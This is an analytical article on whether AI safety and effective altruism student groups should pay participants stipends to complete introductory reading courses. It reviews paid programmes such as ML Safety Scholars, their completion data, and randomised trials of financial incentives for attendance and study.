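# Paying students stipends to complete introductory AI safety reading groups

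## Who has paid students to finish an introductory course, and how much?

Student groups at many universities run short introductory courses on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The format comes from effective altruism (EA) groups, and organisers in both circles call such a course an intro fellowship. It consists of weekly readings and small-group discussions over about two months and, despite the name, is usually unpaid. From 2021 to 2023, however, at least two organisations gave students between $500 and $4,500, and organisers elsewhere debated whether to do the same. Most of that debate concerned completion stipends, fixed sums paid only to participants who finish the course. A narrower alternative is need-based aid, which goes only to participants who say that cost or lost earnings would prevent them from taking part.

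### The format and its spread

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then do it. They work on global poverty, farm animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival, including pandemics and advanced AI.

According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Introductory fellowship*, an intro fellowship typically runs for six to ten weeks in groups of three to ten people. Many local groups use it as an early or middle step between first contact with EA and steady involvement. Each week, participants read articles on their own, then discuss them with a facilitator, often an older student. In *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, Ashley Lin (2021) put the load at one hour of discussion and two hours of reading a week, or about 24 hours over eight weeks. Lin, who was helping to organise the course at the University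 of Pennsylvania, thought the weekly pace too slow for keen students but conceded that new groups could adopt the model easily because syllabuses and discussion guides already existed.

The format was easy to copy, which helped it spread to AI safety. In late 2020, the AI safety discussion group in Cambridge, UK, was still discussing one paper or blog post per meeting, and newcomers without the background tended to stop coming. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a structured curriculum. EA Cambridge tested it in early 2021 with ten people who led AI safety groups elsewhere, then opened it to applicants that summer. The program was called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The summer cohort had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, according to *AGI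 Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021).

For seven weeks, an AGISF participant read for about two hours a week and joined a weekly 90-minute video call with a facilitator and about four others. Participants could then do a four-week project. For the next round, in early 2022, EA Cambridge offered each facilitator an optional £800 but announced no equivalent for participants. It also gave its guides to any group that wanted to run a local version, and university groups, including those at Harvard and MIT, adapted the curriculum for their students.

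### Where the money came from

Student societies can rarely afford to pay their members, but EA groups had unusual backers. In 2022, Bergal and Zabel, grantmakers at the foundation Open Philanthropy, announced a programme that funded student organisers and their groups' expenses at any university. The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February of that year, was another large source. It drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and let outside "regrantors" recommend grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the fund closed.

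Budgets for ordinary EA groups have since shrunk. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports these groups, publishes default grant amounts. In late 2023, its *Group Support Funding* guidelines listed $2,500 to $4,500 a year for smaller groups and $8,000 to $9,000 for larger ones. By January 2026, its *Group Support Grants* page listed $400 to $1,500 for smaller groups, $1,500 to $4,500 for medium ones and $4,500 to $9,000 for larger ones. CEA also stopped paying out group grants for part of the summer of 2025, as it had warned in *Important announcement for groups*. The collapse of FTX cannot fully explain the smaller budgets, because the higher 2023 amounts also came after it. Even with the 2023 amounts, ten $500 stipends would have cost more than a smaller group's default grant for the year.

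### The paid programmes

Penn EA, the effective altruism group at the University of Pennsylvania, paid participants in its general EA course $500 each in autumn 2021. The group had not paid participants before, and its organisers regarded the stipend as an experiment they might not repeat. The course had eight weekly one-hour discussions. Assuming participants also read for two hours a week, which is Lin's estimate for a standard fellowship, the course took 24 hours and the stipend came to about $21 an hour. Someone who read for only one hour a week would have earned about $31 an hour.

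The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, paid for two courses on AI safety in 2022. ML Safety Scholars was by far the larger commitment. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (2022) describes a planned nine-week online course for undergraduates, running from 20 June to 19 August and taking roughly 30 to 40 hours a week including assignments. The course consisted of two weeks of basic machine learning (ML), three of deep learning, the branch of ML behind current AI systems, three of safety, and one for a final project. Students who completed everything received $4,500, which the organisers considered comparable to pay for undergraduate research jobs. For 270 to 360 hours of work, that is about $12 to $17 an hour. Students with a conflict in the last week could skip the final project and receive $4,000, the same hourly rate.

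The Future Fund's regranting programme funded ML Safety Scholars. When a would-be applicant asked in 2023 about another round, an organiser said there would be none that year and gave no reason. The loss of the funder is an obvious possible explanation.

The Center for AI Safety ran Introduction to ML Safety, an abridged course for students who already knew deep learning, from 26 September to 18 November 2022. Those who finished the eight weeks received $1,000. Participants agreed to spend at least five hours a week on the course: about an hour of recorded lectures, one to two hours of reading, one to two hours of written assignments and an hour of discussion. The Center said the stipend was meant to make the course more inclusive and remove financial barriers. For logistical reasons, it could promise payment only to people eligible to work in the United States. Others could take part without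 pay, and the Center said it would try to pay international students already in the country.

The stipend comes to $25 an hour for a student who spent five hours a week on the course. Five hours was the minimum, however, and the organisers warned that the hour of lectures would take more than an hour to digest. A student who needed eight hours a week earned less than $16 an hour. The Center paid facilitators about $30 an hour.

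| Programme | Subject | Dates | Stipend | Hours in all | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn EA intro fellowship | General EA | Autumn 2021, 8 weeks | $500 | 24 (assumes 2 hours of reading a week) | about $21 |
| ML Safety Scholars | Machine learning and AI safety | Summer 2022, 9 weeks | $4,500 | 270–360 | about $12–17 |
| Introduction to ML Safety | Technical AI safety | Autumn 2022, 8 weeks | $1,000 | 40 or more | up to $25 |

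Evidence from any one of these programs applies only loosely to a student group that is considering paying beginners to read about AI risk. Penn's course was a typical reading group, but it covered EA as a whole. ML Safety Scholars was more like a summer job, and its hours left little time for other paid work. Introduction to ML Safety is the closest to a paid AI safety reading group, but participants had to submit homework and needed university mathematics to get in.

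Introduction to ML Safety also continued to pay students after the FTX collapse. The organiser who ruled out another ML Safety Scholars round in 2023 pointed the applicant to a session of this shorter course, from 12 June to 14 August that year, with a much lower stipend than ML Safety Scholars had paid.

### Scher's proposal and its withdrawal

As Penn's experiment was ending, Aaron Scher, a student organiser at another American college group, posted *We should be paying Intro Fellows* on the EA Forum (25 December 2021). It proposed making stipends the norm in EA courses, for facilitators as well as participants. Scher expected payment to widen access and raise completion, and thought that groups could manage the risks to motives and reputation. Scher tentatively suggested that organisers call the money a stipend rather than a payment, avoid sums that were insultingly low or obscenely high,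 and check that participants did the work, perhaps by asking for a short summary of a reading each week. Scher was "pretty sure" that people for whom money was a barrier should get a stipend, and less sure about everyone else.

Scher wrote the post because CEA had refused to fund stipends for participants in a course Scher was running. Scher disclosed the refusal and said CEA's reason was that stipends are not a group expense. The course was probably the one Scher described a month later in *EA Claremont Winter 21/22 Intro Fellowship Retrospective* (2022). That course met online seven times over three and a half weeks of the winter break, and 12 of the 26 accepted applicants completed it. The retrospective does not mention a stipend.

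In both late 2023 and January 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) listed stipends for "participants of an intro fellowship or program" among the things its group grants do not cover. This exclusion also applies to some AI safety courses, because an EA group may use its grant to run an AI safety fellowship. Neither the grants nor the exclusion applies to groups devoted wholly to AI safety, which CEA was sending to Open Philanthropy for their expenses in November 2023.

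Most of the organisers who replied to Scher were doubtful. One from Georgia Tech acknowledged there was "plenty of EA meta money sloshing around out there" (money for building the movement itself), but preferred to spend it on people already committed. The same organiser supported need-based aid with a very simple application, and urged other groups to wait for Penn EA's promised account of its experiment. Another commenter advised clearing any such plan with funders first.

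On 18 January 2023, Scher added a note at the top of the post, reversing its thesis to "We should not be paying Intro Fellows". Scher said the change of mind had come "a while ago", partly because of the comments under the post. FTX had gone bankrupt two months before the note, but Scher did not attribute the change to a lack of money.

### The argument over the word "fellowship"

One of Scher's arguments was that groups broke a norm, and looked bad, by calling an unpaid course a fellowship. In American universities a fellowship is usually an award of money that supports a person's studies or research. Scher said most people think of the Fulbright programme, which pays stipends of tens of thousands of dollars. Scher had first met the intro fellowship through Stanford's EA group, and was so puzzled to find it unpaid that joining was "pretty much a toss up".

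Commenters largely agreed that calling a free series of seminars a fellowship could mislead people, but they rejected the remedy and said the organisers should rename it instead. One suspected that groups had chosen "fellowship" for marketing reasons and reported that some had already switched to "seminar program". The Georgia Tech organiser was open to a change and thought the only obstacle was that everyone used the old name.

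The commenters had the stronger argument, because renaming the course costs nothing and removes the false expectation. Renaming doesn't help students who can't afford to spend the hours unpaid, but that is a separate reason to offer stipends.

The complaint about the name returned in November 2022, without a proposal to pay anyone. *EA Groups Should Rename Intro Fellowships for Better Clarity*, by an organiser at Louisiana State University, argued that "fellowship" oversold a reading group because fellowships are usually paid and prestigious. The word also struck some newcomers as religious, which was a problem for a movement that outsiders sometimes compared to a cult. Georgia Tech was already using "Introductory Seminar", and a commenter reported that EA Oxford had just switched to "seminar programme". Others defended "fellowship" because it lent academic standing.

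### What groups offer in 2025 and 2026

AI safety groups still use the word "fellowship" for introductory courses that come without a stipend. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page for autumn 2026 describes its "Fundamentals Fellowship" as an eight-week reading group. Sections of about ten people meet weekly with two facilitators, the group provides dinner, and there is no work between meetings. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* describes a similar program run by Columbia's AI safety club in spring 2025, with eight weekly two-hour meetings and lunch or dinner provided. In summer 2025, Harvard's AI safety student team, AISST, ran its in-person courses as two-hour sessions with a meal, and participants did the reading during the session. Online participants met for one hour without a meal and did about an hour of reading beforehand.

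In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was already pointing organisers to a version of AGISF that fitted all of the week's reading into a two-hour meeting. This partly solves the problem that stipends were meant to solve. Eight two-hour meetings take 16 hours, a third less than the 24 in Lin's estimate, and students spend some of that time on a meal they would otherwise have had to buy and eat separately. But a student who has to give up a paid shift to attend still loses the wages.

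None of these three groups advertises a stipend for its introductory course. But all three are well-known groups at wealthy universities, and a smaller group elsewhere may still pay its readers. It is also unclear whether the Center for AI Safety pays students on its current course. The website for its AI safety textbook includes the *CAIS Stipend Terms and Conditions*, which cover matters such as tax and the countries to which the Center cannot send money. The terms include no date, course or amount, so they could be left over from an earlier round.

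Stipends are easy to find in research fellowships, the next step after an introductory course. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which works closely with the Harvard and MIT groups, offered up to 15 people $8,000 each for ten weeks of full-time AI safety research, from 2 February to 10 April 2026. It also offered housing, weekday lunches and dinners, and up to $10,000 of computing for each fellow. Assuming a 40-hour week, the cash alone comes to $20 an hour, about what Penn EA paid beginners in 2021. The Initiative chose fellows through an application form, two interviews and, for some mentors, a test task.

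## Do stipends help more students take part and finish?

The case for completion stipends rests on two claims. The first is that students are more likely to finish a course if they are paid for finishing. The second is that a stipend lets some students take part who could not spare the hours without pay. Either claim can be true without the other. A group might raise its completion rate by paying students who already had time, or it might bring in poorer students who then drop out at the same rate as other students.

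In *We should be paying Intro Fellows*, Scher argued that stipends would help more students take part in general EA courses and finish them. Scher conceded that financial incentives do not seem to raise completion rates for college degrees, but expected them to work better for a course lasting a few weeks. Scher also thought that mentioning a stipend in the application would attract students who would otherwise assume they had no time. One participant told Scher that their family would take the course more seriously if it were paid.

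Penn EA could test both claims by comparing its paid autumn 2021 cohort with earlier unpaid ones. Under Scher's post, a commenter asked a Penn organiser how many people had applied and how much the stipend had increased the number of strong applications. Nearly five years later, the write-up that Penn promised does not seem to be public. The most detailed results from a paid course come from ML Safety Scholars.

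### Results from ML Safety Scholars

More than 450 people applied to the Center for AI Safety's summer course in 2022, and the Center admitted just over 100. Of about 104 students, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out, a completion rate of 61%. Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, published a report on it that November.

Thirteen of the dropouts cited personal, family or health reasons, and 12 wanted to spend their time on other things. Eight found the content harder or more time-consuming than expected, and eight had plagiarised. Four never submitted the first assignment or contacted the staff, three had work or school commitments, two were confused by messages from the staff, and six gave no reason. Some students fell into more than one category.

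A larger stipend would probably have solved few of these problems. Applicants had to confirm they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many assumed the figure was exaggerated. Woodside thought clearer warnings would prevent much of the attrition. The report also recommends late days that students can use for any reason, and more help for those who fall behind.

Women were much more likely than men to drop out. Woodside estimated that their odds of leaving were 5.5 times those of men, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. The more common 95% interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 18, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. Among women, 20% left for personal, family or health reasons and 17% because of plagiarism, compared with 9% and 5% of men. These percentages imply that only about 30 women enrolled, so the 17% is about five people. Woodside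 regretted not following up more actively with struggling students, especially women.

The evidence on access comes from a survey of the graduates, most of whom said they would not have done the course without the stipend. Woodside concluded that the money let the programme graduate more than 30 motivated students who "otherwise couldn't have done the program". Five graduates said the stipend was their main motive, which Woodside considered a small downside worth accepting.

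However, some students who said they wouldn't have taken part without the stipend may still have been able to. A student who needed wages for rent would have said in the survey that the stipend was decisive, but so would a student who could have taken a better-paid internship instead. Both situations are plausible for a course that took up most of a summer. Students seldom have to choose between paid work and a reading group that takes three hours a week, so the share who need a stipend is probably much smaller.

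The survey has other limits. It left out the 41 students who dropped out, including any for whom $4,500 was not enough. Graduates answered anonymously, but to collect their final stipend they had to confirm on a separate, named form that they had completed the survey. The response rate was therefore 100%, but only among people who had just benefited from the programme. The 78% who called the stipend about the right size had all already accepted it.

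Ninety per cent of the respondents had already had some contact with EA or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGISF or a similar reading group. The stipend may have helped these students go further, but their answers are weak evidence about whether money brings in people who have never heard of the subject. Of the 63 respondents, 44 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite.

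Most graduates also worked hard for their stipends. On the course, 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week and 78% more than 20, though about a fifth graduated on 20 hours or less.

The staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, almost a fifth of those admitted. At least two appeared to have enrolled with no interest in the content, intending to plagiarise every assignment, and the programme expelled them without pay. Woodside thought the stipend had probably increased plagiarism, but also blamed rigid deadlines and the lack of a clear early policy. He noted that struggling students cheated more. Paying for completed assignments thus encouraged plagiarism as well as completion, and some students who would otherwise have finished did not because of the staff's checks.

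These results don't show whether the stipend raised the completion rate, because everyone who finished was eligible for it and there was no unpaid comparison group. Two in five students did not finish, even though finishing would have made them eligible for $4,500.

### Why an unpaid course did better

In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge ran AGISF without paying participants. It accepted 168 people from about 260 applicants, and about 120 (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. That rate is ten percentage points above the completion rate at ML Safety Scholars, but the difference doesn't show that stipends are useless or harmful.

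The two courses' workloads were too different for a fair comparison. AGISF participants had about 25 hours of reading and discussion over seven weeks, while ML Safety Scholars required more than that every week. ML Safety Scholars was also more selective, admitting fewer than one applicant in four, while AGISF admitted about two in three. Stricter selection should have helped ML Safety Scholars and the heavier workload should have hurt it, but the size of each effect is unknown. Lockdowns may also have made an online discussion group unusually attractive in 2021.

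The two programs also defined "finish" differently. An AGISF participant could miss a call, skip the exercises and still count towards the 71%. To graduate from ML Safety Scholars, a student had to pass all but two of the assignments, usually with at least 70%. Woodside had relaxed this rule from a stricter one during the course because about six students would otherwise probably not have graduated in time. Without those six, the ML Safety Scholars completion rate would have been 55%.

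Scher's winter course at Claremont, apparently unpaid, kept 46% of its participants. The paid programme's retention rate therefore falls between those of two unpaid ones. Differences in format and in what counted as finishing could easily produce a spread that wide, even if stipends had no effect.

### Trials of paying people to attend

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who is offered money. No published trial seems to have tested stipends in an AI safety or EA reading group. The closest match in format comes from voluntary classes for parents whose young children behave disruptively. Like a reading group, these classes run for a limited number of sessions, give no grades and lose many of the people who sign up.

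Hodson and colleagues (2025), in *Financial incentives increase engagement with parenting programs for disruptive behavior problems*, pooled eight comparisons of paid and unpaid parents. Three of the eight did not assign parents fully at random. The courses had 4 to 14 sessions, and a parent with perfect attendance could expect $28 to $360 in 2024 dollars. The review reports joining and finishing separately.

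When an invitation came with money, the odds that a parent would join were 1.40 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.65). Among those who joined, the odds of reaching the attendance threshold were 1.76 times as high (1.17 to 2.66). If that second effect applied to a reading group that 60% of members would finish unpaid, about 73% would finish with a stipend.

That 73% is an average, and results varied widely between trials. Hodson and colleagues calculated that a new trial's odds ratio would probably fall between 0.52 and 6.05. In the same imaginary reading group, the completion rate with payment could then be anywhere from 44% to 90%. In the five comparisons that reported the average number of sessions attended, the difference was close to zero.

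The size of the payment may explain some of the variation. In the three comparisons with the strongest effects, parents received a guaranteed sum worth at least $20 a session in today's money. Two trials that offered less than the US minimum wage for the time found lower attendance among the paid parents. One of them paid $16 for attending all ten sessions, which is similar to a completion stipend.

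A trial in British adult literacy classes had a similarly discouraging result. Researchers randomly assigned 29 classes, one of which they later excluded, and offered learners in half of them £5 for each session attended. Those learners came to about 1.5 fewer sessions than the others, and their reading scores were no better. Small payments may well be worse than none, but Penn EA's $500 stipend worked out at more than $60 a meeting, so the trial is weak evidence about stipends of that size.

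Higher attendance also doesn't guarantee that a course achieves its purpose. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's *Parent Academy* trial offered parents 12 classes on helping their children with English and mathematics. One group of parents received £30 a session, another received nothing, and a third had no classes. According to the foundation's *EEF publishes new evaluation reports*, the paid parents were more likely to attend, but their children did no better at school than the children of parents who had no classes. The effect was 0.01 standard deviations in mathematics and zero in reading. The classes themselves may have been ineffective, a problem that paying people to attend could not fix.

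Encouraging text messages can also keep people coming, and they are cheaper than stipends. Chande, Luca and colleagues followed 1,179 adults in free British literacy and numeracy courses, where about a quarter of learners stopped attending within ten weeks. The messages cut the proportion who stopped by 36% and raised average attendance by 7%. A student group that only wants better attendance could try messages before $500 stipends, although messages won't help someone who has to be at work.

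### Trials of paying students to study

Payments for academic work have a weaker record. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reported trials in 203 American schools with about 27,000 pupils. The trial most like a reading group was in Dallas, where seven- and eight-year-olds in 21 randomly chosen schools earned $2 for each book they read, up to 20 books a semester. To be paid, they had to score at least 80% on a short computer quiz about the book. Pupils in another 21 schools received no payment.

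Over the year, the paid pupils' reading scores rose by 0.012 standard deviations relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. Scores rose by 0.173 standard deviations among pupils who took the test in English and fell by 0.118 among those in bilingual classes, although the fall could be due to chance. Fryer could not count the books that pupils read in the unpaid schools, so the trial did not establish whether the money made children read more, which is the question most relevant to a reading group organiser.

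Fryer paid pupils in New York for their scores on a series of tests and pupils in Chicago for their grades in five core subjects. Neither scheme raised scores on the state tests. The Chicago pupils earned slightly better grades and about two more credits, or half a class, but both results were of borderline statistical significance. The trials could not reliably detect effects below 0.15 standard deviations, so they may have missed small gains.

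In the abstract of an earlier version, a 2010 working paper, Fryer concluded that payments raise achievement when they reward inputs, such as reading a book, but not when they reward results. That would have supported the case for stipends, since attending a discussion is an input. But in the 2011 version he found no overall effect on test scores in any city, and he only speculated about why the cities differed.

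Fryer summarised two trials with university students, who are closer in age to the people in AI safety groups. At a large Canadian university, Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos offered some first-year students up to $5,000 for keeping at least a B average, and $1,000 for at least a C+. At the University of Amsterdam, Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw offered first-year students €227 or €681 for completing all the year's requirements on time, which was effectively a completion stipend. Both teams found small and statistically insignificant effects.

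Results pooled from more trials are slightly more positive. *Effects of performance-based financial incentives on higher education students* (Lintner, 2024) combined 18 randomised trials covering 20,286 students. The payments increased the number of credits students earned and marginally improved their grade averages. They worked no better when they were larger or aimed at low-income students. Lintner concluded that universities should offer modest sums that many students can earn.

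Payment can also backfire when the target is too high. *Performance Incentives in Education* (2025), a Lund University working paper, reports a field experiment in which payments for reaching set course grades lowered students' performance, particularly among weaker students with high targets. The Center for AI Safety tied stipends to graded homework, and this result is a reason to be careful about doing so. It matters less for a group that pays for attendance, because almost anyone can attend.

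Scher reasonably guessed that incentives would work better in a short course than in a degree. A university student already has strong reasons to finish a degree and may lack the ability or preparation to get higher grades, so a few hundred dollars makes little difference. Someone in a voluntary reading group loses almost nothing by quitting, and can earn the stipend by turning up and doing the reading. The results of the parenting trials fit this explanation, but many participants had low incomes, and students at wealthy universities may respond less. A stipend of several hundred dollars would probably raise attendance at an eight-week AI safety course, perhaps by ten percentage points, though that estimate is rough. It is much less certain that those students would learn more.

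### Need-based aid or a stipend for everyone

There is less evidence for the access claim, but it points the same way. In three of the parenting trials that Hodson and colleagues reviewed, parents who joined with an offer of money had lower incomes than those who joined without one. In one, average household income was about $22,000 in the paid group and $29,000 in the unpaid group. LaSota, Polanin and Perna (2021) combined 86 studies of grants for college students and found small positive effects on enrolment, persistence and completion. Lintner's finding that schemes for low-income students worked no better doesn't contradict this evidence, because it concerns the grades and credits of students who had already enrolled.

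If stipends matter most to people who are short of money, a group could offer them only to those people. *We should be paying Intro Fellows* suggests identifying them by asking applicants whether "the financial burden would inhibit your ability to complete this Fellowship". The Georgia Tech organiser also supported need-based aid, and doubted that a group could afford to pay every participant enough to let them meaningfully cut back on outside work.

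A student who gives up three hours of work a week at $15 an hour loses $360 over eight weeks, which Penn's $500 stipend more than covers. The doubt is therefore overstated for a stipend that large, but it is fair for smaller stipends and for students whose employers won't let them drop a single short shift.

A more serious weakness of completion stipends as a way to widen access is that they arrive at the end. A student who needs each week's wages to buy food can't wait two months for a payment. A student who gives up paid work to take part, then has to leave in week six after a family emergency, loses both the wages and the stipend. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless relied on completion stipends to widen access to Introduction to ML Safety. It made the same argument in *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, its announcement of the February to April 2023 round, although the stipend had fallen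 from $1,000 to $500 and the minimum hours had not changed. If the Center kept records of who applied and finished in each round, they would provide a rough test of whether the amount mattered.

Need-based aid can avoid both problems if a group pays it weekly or in advance. Its main drawback is that students have to ask for it. The Penn organiser worried that students might feel bad about applying for aid, "especially from a group focused on altruism", where members discuss people far poorer than themselves. A newcomer may also not want to reveal money troubles to the fellow students who lead the discussions. Some of those who most need the money would then stay away without the organisers knowing.

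A group can make it easier for students to ask for a stipend. The Georgia Tech organiser wanted the application form to come with a clear statement that anyone who could use the money should take it. A tick box with no request for proof would come close to that. The box would be better on a separate form, seen only by someone who does not choose the participants, so that applicants need not fear that ticking it will count against them. Some students would take money they did not need, but the group would still spend less than if it paid everyone.

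Need-based aid is better for improving access, because students can receive it before they have to choose between the course and a work shift. A universal completion stipend makes more sense if the aim is to keep people attending, though a group would first have to decide whether it wants everyone to stay.

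## Does payment attract or keep the wrong people?

Some organisers would rather have some students drop out of each group than offer a completion stipend, because they fear it would keep uninterested students in the group. They also worry that money might attract applicants who care about nothing else, make curious participants less curious, or give participants a reason to agree with what they read. The evidence on these four effects is uneven, and most of it concerns general EA courses.

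### Keeping people who would otherwise leave

The Penn EA organiser who replied to Scher worried more about people staying for the money than about people coming for it. The organiser wrote that EA intro fellowships commonly failed when a group had about one engaged member and three to five who clearly weren't engaged. After two or three weeks, the organiser wanted to tell the unengaged members that they could leave with no hard feelings. A completion stipend instead encourages them to stay. Students who don't plan to take the ideas seriously keep coming because they feel obliged to, the discussion gets duller, and the meetings become a chore for the members who do care.

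The Georgia Tech organiser thought that even one uninterested member could seriously damage a group. This organiser had been drawn to EA partly because the other people in the group were thoughtful and cared about the subject. In *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, Lin observed that uninterested people tend to drop out of weekly courses, and thought this was often good for the discussion.

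Yale's EA group once used a similar argument to justify admitting few people. According to its *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*, less engaged participants "can set unwanted norms". That summer the group took 16 of 80 applicants for an unpaid online course. One withdrew before it began, and the other 15 finished, with average attendance of 95%. The organisers attributed these results partly to the pandemic, which had left students with free time and little company.

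All of this evidence comes from facilitators' accounts, and nobody seems to have compared discussions in paid and unpaid groups. Scher had not noticed the problem as a facilitator but called it "obviously very important".

How much a stipend changes a group depends on how many people it keeps. Suppose it raises completion from 60% to 70%. One finisher in seven is then there because of the stipend, and a group that began with five people ends with half an extra member on average. People who stay because of the money aren't necessarily bored. About a third of those who dropped out of ML Safety Scholars, for example, had personal, family or health reasons. Supporters hope stipends will keep interested students who would otherwise take an extra shift at work.

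Payment also makes attendance a weaker sign of interest. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the courses that grew out of AGISF, breaks up groups with low attendance so that participants always have engaged peers, according to its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*. This works because someone who keeps coming to an unpaid course probably wants to be there, so an organiser who pays for attendance needs another way to identify engaged participants.

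Completion is a weak measure of success. In November 2022, a Tufts University organiser estimated that 2 to 10% of students who start an EA intro fellowship engage with EA afterwards. The organiser gave no data for this range, but even at 10%, most students who finish would not engage afterwards. If 100 students start and a stipend raises the number who finish from 60 to 70, the gain depends on whether any of the extra ten engage afterwards. Students who stayed only for the money seem less likely to do so, while those who needed the stipend to free up the time may be just as likely as other finishers.

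BlueDot Impact measured an outcome closer to what AI safety groups want, which is whether participants went on to work in the field. It offered 342 people places on its 2022 course, and staff often did not know who attended. They later looked up what the participants were doing and surveyed them in January 2024. The number working roughly full-time on AI safety had risen from 18 to 123. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied. BlueDot credited the course with the other 20, about 6% of those offered a place. A campus group of beginners should probably expect a lower figure, but it could survey its own alumni in the same way a year or two later.

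A group could pay by the session, so that someone who wants to leave after three meetings doesn't have to attend five more to get paid for those three. In the third week, it could remind everyone that they may stop and keep what they have earned.

### Drawing people who want only the money

The fear of opportunists peaked in the spring of 2022, when FTX was giving large sums to EA. *The Vultures Are Circling*, an April forum post by the pseudonymous CitizenTen, warned that people online were advising each other to fake interest in a cause to win grants. CitizenTen had heard of chat servers devoted to gaming the applications. When a reader asked for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that it was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to", and that the behaviour was not yet common.

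Oliver Habryka, who leads the online forum LessWrong, made a more careful version of the argument the next month. When EA had little money, he argued, newcomers had few reasons to join unless they agreed with its aims, so members could trust each other easily. Once billions of dollars were on offer, nobody could tell whether a stranger at a conference shared those aims or wanted "a big share of the pie". Habryka feared that EA would become what economists call a market for lemons, where buyers cannot tell good products from bad and the sellers of good ones gradually leave.

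Ben Kuhn went further that May, arguing that opportunists would gain power, sabotage the flow of information and eventually take over almost completely. He reasoned mainly from how managers behave in large companies. Several commenters were unconvinced, and one pointed out that people who want more than a first grant have to show results.

The argument has resumed with the prospect of new donations from people who have grown rich in the AI industry. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* complains that the collapse of FTX ended the earlier discussion before anyone resolved it. *Maybe this will sound impolite* asks whether it is wise to advertise that $37 billion to $100 billion may be coming. Its author added in the comments that people who treat the work as "just another job" may turn out fine, but the real worry is scammers.

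A reading group's stipend is a poor target for scammers. CitizenTen was writing about teenagers who received more than the median American salary, and about a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions. Penn students had to spend eight weeks discussing ethics with strangers to collect $500, and a student who only wanted money could get a campus job instead.

The Penn organiser expected to worry more about opportunists if stipends reached about $5,000. ML Safety Scholars paid nearly that much, and Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports five graduates whose main motive was the money and at least two students who seemed to have enrolled only to cheat. More graduates may have come mainly for the money, since they had reason to give a more admirable motive. Still, most of those admitted do not seem to have been opportunists, and the hourly pay was no higher than Penn's.

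Unpaid courses also select people, partly by how much free time and money they have. In *EA and the current funding situation*, Will MacAskill (2022), one of the movement's founders, acknowledged that EA's early frugality appealed disproportionately to people willing to live on very little and put off others who could have contributed a great deal. A stipend may therefore bring in some students organisers want to reach.

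### Checks and screening

In *We should be paying Intro Fellows*, Scher proposed deterring opportunists by advertising the course carefully and making sure that participants did the work. Students who have to summarise a reading every week have less to gain from pretending to be interested. The Georgia Tech organiser replied that such checks take up organisers' time, make the course feel like a class and may leave those who fail them resentful of EA. Weekly summaries are also a much weaker check than they were in 2021, because a chatbot can write one in seconds. Discussing the reading with participants still works as a check, and facilitators do that anyway.

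A group could instead try to screen out uninterested applicants. Yale's organisers tried this in their unpaid EA course, scoring applicants on qualities such as altruism, open-mindedness and enthusiasm, first from written answers and then in interviews. But some students who had barely got in became extremely active members, which made the organisers wonder whom they had been rejecting.

Two of them, McCurdy and Woodside (who later managed ML Safety Scholars), checked the interview scores against what participants did later. They ranked the members of each cohort by engagement, from those who became president of the group to those who dropped out and never reappeared, and calculated the correlation between the interview ranking and the engagement ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the interviews predicted the order perfectly, and 0 that they didn't help predict it.

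| Yale cohort | Correlation between interview score and later engagement |
|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | −0.23 |
| Autumn 2019 | 0.10 |
| Spring 2020 | 0.01 |
| Summer 2020 | −0.07 |

None of the four differs significantly from zero. Yale withdrew its advice that other groups should be selective. It planned to admit everyone who completed the application, came to the interview, could commit the time and did not seem flatly opposed to EA's ideas.

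The finding is not decisive, because with about 15 people in a cohort, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant. The average correlation across the four cohorts is about −0.05, with a margin of error of around ±0.3, so the interviews may have had some modest value that could not be detected in a sample this small.

Commenters raised another problem, which was that Yale could compare only the people it had admitted, who all had fairly high scores. One commenter compared this to professional basketball, where height is a poor predictor of which players earn most, even though teams are right to choose tall people. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring rounds, but agreed that the problem could be serious in summer 2020, when they interviewed 40 people for about 15 places.

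The EA group at the London School of Economics had slightly more success using trial discussions to select applicants. It put four to six applicants in an online room, gave them an article and some problems to discuss, and had a facilitator take notes. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher in these sessions later scored 0.74 standard deviations higher for the quality of their contributions to the course. Written applications did not predict the quality of contributions, and the total application score did not predict engagement with the group. The sample was small, and facilitators made both sets of ratings, so their first impressions may have influenced their later ratings. Even so, a trial discussion is a sensible way to select people who will contribute well to discussions.

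Neither group paid its participants. Applicants for a paid course have an extra reason to act enthusiastic, and an interviewer who struggles to recognise real interest will probably miss faked interest too. Screening is therefore a weak way to exclude people who apply for the money, though a $500 stipend may attract few of them.

### Weakening an interest that was already there

Psychologists have studied for half a century whether paying people for an activity they already enjoy can reduce their interest in it. They call this effect undermining, and economists call it crowding out. The usual explanation is that people who are paid to do something start to see the money as their reason for doing it, and lose interest when the money stops.

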